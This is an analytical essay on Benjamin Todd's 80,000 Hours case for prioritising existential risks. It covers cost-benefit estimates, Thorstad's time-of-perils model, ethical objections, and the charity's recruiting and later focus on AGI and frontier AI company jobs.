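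The estimate for careers also has an arithmetic problem. Todd suggests that 10,000 talented young people could reduce the risks by about 1%, and that each would therefore save 1,000 lives. If he means a full percentage point, the total is 100 million lives, or 10,000 each. If he means 1% of a 3% risk, the total is 3 million lives, or 300 each. Even 300 is more than the 130 or so he thinks someone could save by giving $1 million to the Against Malaria Foundation over a lifetime. But he doesn't explain why 10,000 people would achieve either reduction.

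### What governments should spend

Government spending on safety can be justified even if it does less good per dollar than the best health charity. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for matters such as road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

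They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. If the package lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. On assumptions they find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

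The weak point is again the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Under their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is only about a thirtieth of the risk if Ord's estimates are right. If his estimates are ten times too high, the package would have to remove a third of the risk to break even, and a reduction that large is much harder to believe.

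The argument for pandemic prevention is better supported because it doesn't assume an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost.

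They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly because the argument from future generations "overshoots". If extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem but supports a weaker conclusion than Todd's. The package costs up to $80,000 per life saved worldwide, which is a bargain for a rich government but over ten times what Todd says it costs to save a life with bed nets. To argue that anyone who wants to do the most good should put these risks first, Todd must either show a much lower cost per life or count the value of future generations.

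### Future generations and the time of perils

It seems obvious that a higher risk of extinction makes preventing it more valuable. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that it often doesn't. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

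At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything after it. Multiplying the two gives

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

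The benefit of halving the risk doesn't depend on the size of *r*. A higher *r* means that there is more danger to remove, but also that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. Half a century of life for everyone on Earth is still an enormous benefit, but it is far smaller than Sagan's 500 trillion lives.

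Thorstad tries several changes to the model. In one, each century is worth more than the last. This makes preventing extinction more valuable, but the increase is smallest for people who think the risk is high. In another, the risk is cut by a tenth in every future century. Even that is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%.

What rescues the long-term case is the "time of perils" on which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also relied, with risk high now but very low later. If risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, halving a 20% risk today would be worth about 1,000 centuries instead of half of one. But the dangerous period has to be short. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20%:

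| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

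Todd's original title compares the present with the past, but the argument from future generations depends on the danger declining in the future. One might expect the danger to keep rising, since there will be more new technology.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague. He argues that even if all nations acted as one, a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, far short of the change in priorities that the argument needs. Others, including Sagan and Elon Musk, look to settlements in space. These would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. A colony on Mars would be a poor defence against a hostile superintelligence. Thorstad takes the economists' Kuznets curve more seriously, but he doubts that governments will make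 choices as good as it requires.

Thorstad sets aside in a footnote the argument that matters most for Todd's case, which is that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. Much of the danger from AI could also come from a single transition. If people build machines more capable than themselves and stay in control, they may not have to face that danger again. This supports Todd's case because most of his 3% comes from AI. But Todd also expects advanced AI to speed up technology in general, and he lists newly invented weapons of mass destruction among the problems that could follow. AI could therefore just as easily lengthen the dangerous period.

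MacAskill has raised a related doubt about whether we live at the most influential time in history. If humanity may last for a million centuries, it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours mattered most, and we should believe that only on very strong evidence. Later generations will probably also know more about how to improve the future, which is a reason to save resources for them. One reply is that we should expect early centuries to matter more than most, because only people who live before a catastrophe can prevent it. Todd's argument also requires only that acting now does more good than waiting, not that ours is the single most influential century.

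Todd also doesn't have to be sure that a time of perils exists. He tells readers who think civilisation is bound to end soon that there is a large enough chance it will last a very long time. In Thorstad's terms, a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after this century makes halving a 20% risk worth about 100 centuries in expectation. A critic would have to show that a short time of perils is very unlikely to defeat the long-term case, but Thorstad shows only that the arguments for one are weak. The drawback of Todd's reply is that it makes the priority of these risks depend on a possibility that nobody can assess with much confidence.

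Ranking extinction far above lesser disasters also assumes that the population would recover from the lesser ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because survivors could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have. If births never made up for the losses, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could leave every later generation a tenth smaller. Extinction would still be worse, but smaller disasters could also do vast long-term harm. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a forum summary of their work, puts providing bed nets in the same broad category as preventing extinction, since both do good mainly by changing how many people live.

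### Ethical objections

Some people deny that future lives should count in this way. On a person-affecting view, we owe much more to people who exist or will exist anyway than to people who might never exist, so failing to create 500 trillion people wrongs none of them. Todd doesn't find such views compelling. He adds that preventing extinction would still save present lives fairly cheaply, and that anyone unsure about the ethics should keep humanity's options open.

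The claim about present lives depends on the cost estimates. Someone with a person-affecting view should agree with Todd if the cost is $100 or $1,000 per life, but should buy bed nets if it is Lewis's $300,000. Todd partly accepts this, saying that global health or mental health could come first for people who hold such a view and also think the risks are hard to reduce. His advice to keep options open suits undecided people better than those who have thought about future generations and concluded that they count for little.

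Another objection is that the future might be bad. Todd thinks this is unlikely because people want a good future and will try to create one, and he believes there has been significant moral progress over the last few centuries. Factory farming is a counterexample, since the animals who suffer have no say in what people want. Todd expects it to decline as people grow richer and meat substitutes improve. So far the evidence is mixed. 80,000 Hours reports that the share of vegetarians and vegans has stayed roughly flat over 20 years of campaigning, while companies' promises to stop using eggs from caged hens have spared around a billion birds from cages.

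Todd also argues that if humanity survives, later generations can study whether its future is worth having and change course. This argument works only if those generations are free and willing to change course. He acknowledges in a footnote that it fails for someone who expects no moral progress. Elsewhere he acknowledges that a totalitarian government with perfect surveillance might last for millennia and be worse than extinction. Some researchers use the term "s-risks" for risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and Todd agrees that preventing them could matter even more than preventing extinction. He still puts extinction first, mainly because other proposals for improving the long-term future are less well developed.

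## How the case was used to recruit people

80,000 Hours exists to change what people do for a living, so Todd wanted readers who accepted his essay's argument to apply for advice and then take jobs reducing the risks.

### The appeals on the page

80,000 Hours offers a free copy of Ord's *The Precipice* to anyone who joins its newsletter near the top of the current page, before Todd has argued for anything. A few paragraphs later, Todd offers one-on-one support to readers who want to work on the risks. The page ends with links to a guide to suitable careers and an application for advice, and with an offer of another free book for newsletter subscribers, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The book offers are later additions, since the books came out in 2020 and 2022.

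Todd's closing appeal is much less guarded than the argument before it. He tells readers that their generation could "help cause the end of everything" or become one of the most important in history. In an earlier section, he explains who might reasonably disagree and accepts that some people need to concentrate on their own lives for now, but he invites readers to skip that section if they would rather go straight to ways of contributing.

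Todd also wants some readers to recruit others. Because he is unsure which risks are largest and what to do about them, he recommends building up resources to use later, such as money or skills. He thinks building a community may be better still, because it can grow faster. If someone spent a year on one-on-one outreach, he writes, "it's not out of the question" that they would find one other person with relevant expertise. He calls this an annual return of about 100%.

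That is a best case presented as a rate of return. It also counts people rather than work. Someone who spends a year recruiting does no research in that time, so the cause makes up the lost work only after the new person has worked for a year. As a rough comparison, the number of technical AI safety researchers grew from about 20 in 2017 to 600 in 2025, or about 53% a year. Doubling every year would have produced more than 5,000. Even 53% is remarkable, but it has many causes besides outreach, so it doesn't show what one recruiter can achieve.

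### From reader to recruit

80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published how many people read the essay. The best evidence of its circulation is the EA Newsletter (2018), which recommended it as an "in-depth" article in an issue sent to 50,395 subscribers on 9 January 2018. Many of them probably never opened the link. The subscribers had signed up for news about effective altruism, so they didn't represent the general public, but they were the kind of people 80,000 Hours most wanted to reach, because it mainly coached people who already had some involvement in the movement.

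80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) shows what happened to visitors to the whole website in a typical month.

| Stage, September 2017 | Number |
|---|---|
| Visitors to the website | 162,640 |
| Spent at least five minutes reading a problem profile or career review | 3,042 |
| Applied for coaching | 225 |
| Applicants the charity most wanted to coach | 43 |
| People coached | 41 |
| Large plan changes expected within 18 months | about 8 |

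80,000 Hours measures its success mainly by plan changes. It records a plan change when someone reports switching career plans because of the charity and expects to do more good as a result. Staff then rate the change by its size and likely impact. The large changes in the table are rated 10, which usually means the person has entered one of the careers the charity recommends most.

About one visitor in 4,000 received coaching, so the charity was looking for a few unusual people rather than trying to persuade the general public. It spent $65,000 that month, or about $8,100 for each large plan change it expected. It considers the cost per change an overestimate because much of the money went to longer-term investments. If a career spent on these risks would save 1,000 lives, as Todd estimates, recruiting people at that price would be very good value.

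Large plan changes rose from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017, mainly because the charity stopped giving workshops and put two full-time staff on individual advice. Part of the rise came from extra efforts to assess the charity's impact. In the two months when staff made these efforts, they recorded 11 and 13 large changes, compared with about 7 in a normal month. Without the extra efforts, the total for the year might have been nearer 40. Even at 50 a year, it would take 200 years to find the 10,000 talented young people Todd imagines in the essay.

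The effect on AI safety was proportionally much larger. By the end of 2017, over 15 people in graduate school were aiming to do technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours, nearly as many as were already doing it full-time. One of them had published a paper and three were working on their own. The recruits were typically in their early to mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject and already knew of effective altruism. They told the charity that its material on AI safety was more concrete about next steps than anything else they had found. This suggests practical guidance mattered to them at least as much as a general case like Todd's.

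None of these figures isolates the effect of the essay. The September figures predate the essay, which is neither a problem profile nor a career review. On average, people reported a large plan change about two years after first using the website, so anyone the essay drew in would typically have appeared in the figures for late 2019. The closest thing to evidence about a single page is for the charity's profile of AI risk, which had about 3,000 readers a month and produced one or two strong candidates for coaching.

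### What the surveys show

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that also funded 80,000 Hours, surveyed about 200 people between September and November 2020 whom its staff and advisers expected to do a great deal of good. Most were involved or interested in work on the long-term future. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, 80,000 Hours was among the influences they credited most, along with university groups and the writings of Bostrom and others. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit given to the 34 listed influences, while books, blog posts and other content received 20–30%.

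Most of the effects the survey recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, a period that includes the essay's first year. But the sample was small, and Rose warns that it consists mainly of success stories. People who read the material and lost interest, or found it off-putting, were unlikely to be invited.

About ten times as many people answered Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which wasn't limited to invited respondents. It asked them to choose up to three factors that had most increased their ability to do good, and 37.1% chose the 80,000 Hours website. A separate question asked what had harmed their involvement in the movement, and 9.6% named 80,000 Hours, more than any other answer except personal contacts. It may have ranked so high only because more people had come across it.

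In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reports similar results from the 2024 survey. Of the respondents, 59% said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, and 34% named it as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good. This is strong evidence that the charity helped build the movement, but weaker evidence that it recruited people to work on existential risk, because the movement also works on global poverty and animal welfare.

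Job placements are easier to check than influence. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found positions in 2024 through its online job board, and it thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. Some would presumably have found the same vacancy elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) describes a survey of 91 organisations, in which the 45 that gave usable answers found about a fifth of their top candidates through the board. They also reported more weak applicants than before.

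Paid advertising did less well. The charity spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then cut back on them because they weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It kept offering free books, having given away almost 123,000 between 2022 and 2024.

### From several risks to AGI

In 2017, Todd wanted a movement "concerned with safeguarding civilisation in general". He thought the most dangerous technology might be one nobody had invented yet, and he directed readers to work on nuclear security, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016 but continued to research careers in many other areas.

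In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the world through the arrival of AGI. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, but would keep its older material online. The main reason it gave for the change was that AGI by 2030 was plausible and few people were working on the risks.

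In the essay, Todd argued that broad efforts, such as improving how governments make decisions, are most attractive when people are unsure which dangers matter, and that resources should gradually shift to specific risks as they get closer. On this view, narrowing the focus to AI makes sense if AGI is near. But the charity has since become less confident about when AGI will arrive. After January 2026 it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above one half.

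The September 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* has a link to AI careers in the main menu, but the list of core problems still includes engineered pandemics, global health, factory farming and climate change.

Todd's career guide shows the same change of emphasis. 80,000 Hours scheduled a new edition with Penguin Random House for late May 2026, adding two chapters on AI, one about its effects on jobs and one about why it is the most pressing problem. Although the charity had narrowed its focus, it went ahead with a general career book, partly because it expected the book to reach more people. Newsletter sign-ups had been 212% higher in the month after the previous edition's 2023 launch than in the month before.

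In September 2017, the charity was looking for about 40 people among 160,000 visitors. Its appeals now extend well beyond possible recruits. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) addresses people who can't switch careers and argues that public pressure on governments could matter even more than what AI companies do.

### Criticisms of the recruiting

One criticism is that the advice draws people away from other good work. When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced its new strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Rocky welcomed the work on AI but wanted it to have a separate name, so that the charity could still help people enter other causes. Rocky argued that smaller groups couldn't quickly replace an adviser that had built up experience and trust over thirteen years. If transformative AI is five years away, the world also needs specialists in nuclear weapons and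 pandemics to do their best work now, including those who don't believe the forecasts.

80,000 Hours replied that it might still create a separate website, but that for now it was deciding how to use its existing staff and site. It felt the site didn't convey how urgent it believed AI to be, and wanted to be honest about that. It agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important, and said its older articles would still be useful to people sceptical about AI. This is a fair defence of the charity's honesty, but old articles go out of date, and a reader who wants to work on malaria will find less help than before. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the ranking of causes that Todd's essay defends.

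The count of plan changes doesn't settle this, because it omits what people would otherwise have achieved. Someone who leaves a good career in global health for AI safety counts as a gain, and the size of the gain depends on how highly the charity's own staff rate the new career.

Self-reporting may also exaggerate the charity's part in the change. People can't know what they would have done without a particular article or conversation, and they may give too much credit to an organisation that has just advised them for free. A friend or a student group could also claim credit for the same career. Of nine people who took jobs at effective altruist organisations in 2017, three were already fairly involved in the movement, and 80,000 Hours helped them mainly by telling them about a vacancy.

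80,000 Hours calls its measures "highly imperfect proxies". It reported that 30% of the people behind its large plan changes hadn't yet passed a major milestone, such as getting a place on a graduate course, and that only 40% had started to have an impact. It could therefore be overstating its effect on the people it knows about, and it could also be missing many others who changed their plans without telling it.

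A more serious worry is that some recruits have made the danger worse. Several of 80,000 Hours' career reviews recommend jobs at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), its main advice on the subject, says "it's complicated". It accepts that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably speed up progress towards dangerous systems, but rates some jobs in safety research, governance and information security among the best available. People in those jobs can use the newest models and far more computing power than outsiders have.

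Even safety research can speed up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably accelerated the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much safety research still reduces risk overall. It rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, because the person hired is probably better at the work than the next candidate. It also warns that high pay makes it hard to leave, and that colleagues may gradually make a worried employee less concerned.

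80,000 Hours' advice on working at AI companies has become more cautious. The original version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that "many roles" had high potential for reducing risks, while the August 2024 revision said "some roles". *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that events over the intervening year had made the charity more concerned about people working for these companies.

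Several people who knew the companies well went further in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly backed the departing researcher's view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Benton (2026), who had just left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. In November, Williams (2026) extended the criticism to the effective altruism movement as a whole in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

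Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, published the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October 2026. He accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, including better information and resources, but argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He is also recruiting, since he wants safety-minded staff to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design.

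Bengio and 80,000 Hours agree that most jobs at these companies add to the danger. They disagree about the safety jobs, and neither has a measurement that could settle the question. The charity's point about replacing staff applies here too. If good people are hard to replace, a company that loses its most careful researchers will probably do worse safety work, so their leaving does harm unless they achieve more elsewhere. There are now more places where they might do that, including government institutes and non-profit research groups as well as METR and LawZero. 80,000 Hours last substantially updated its advice in August 2024, two years before these resignations.
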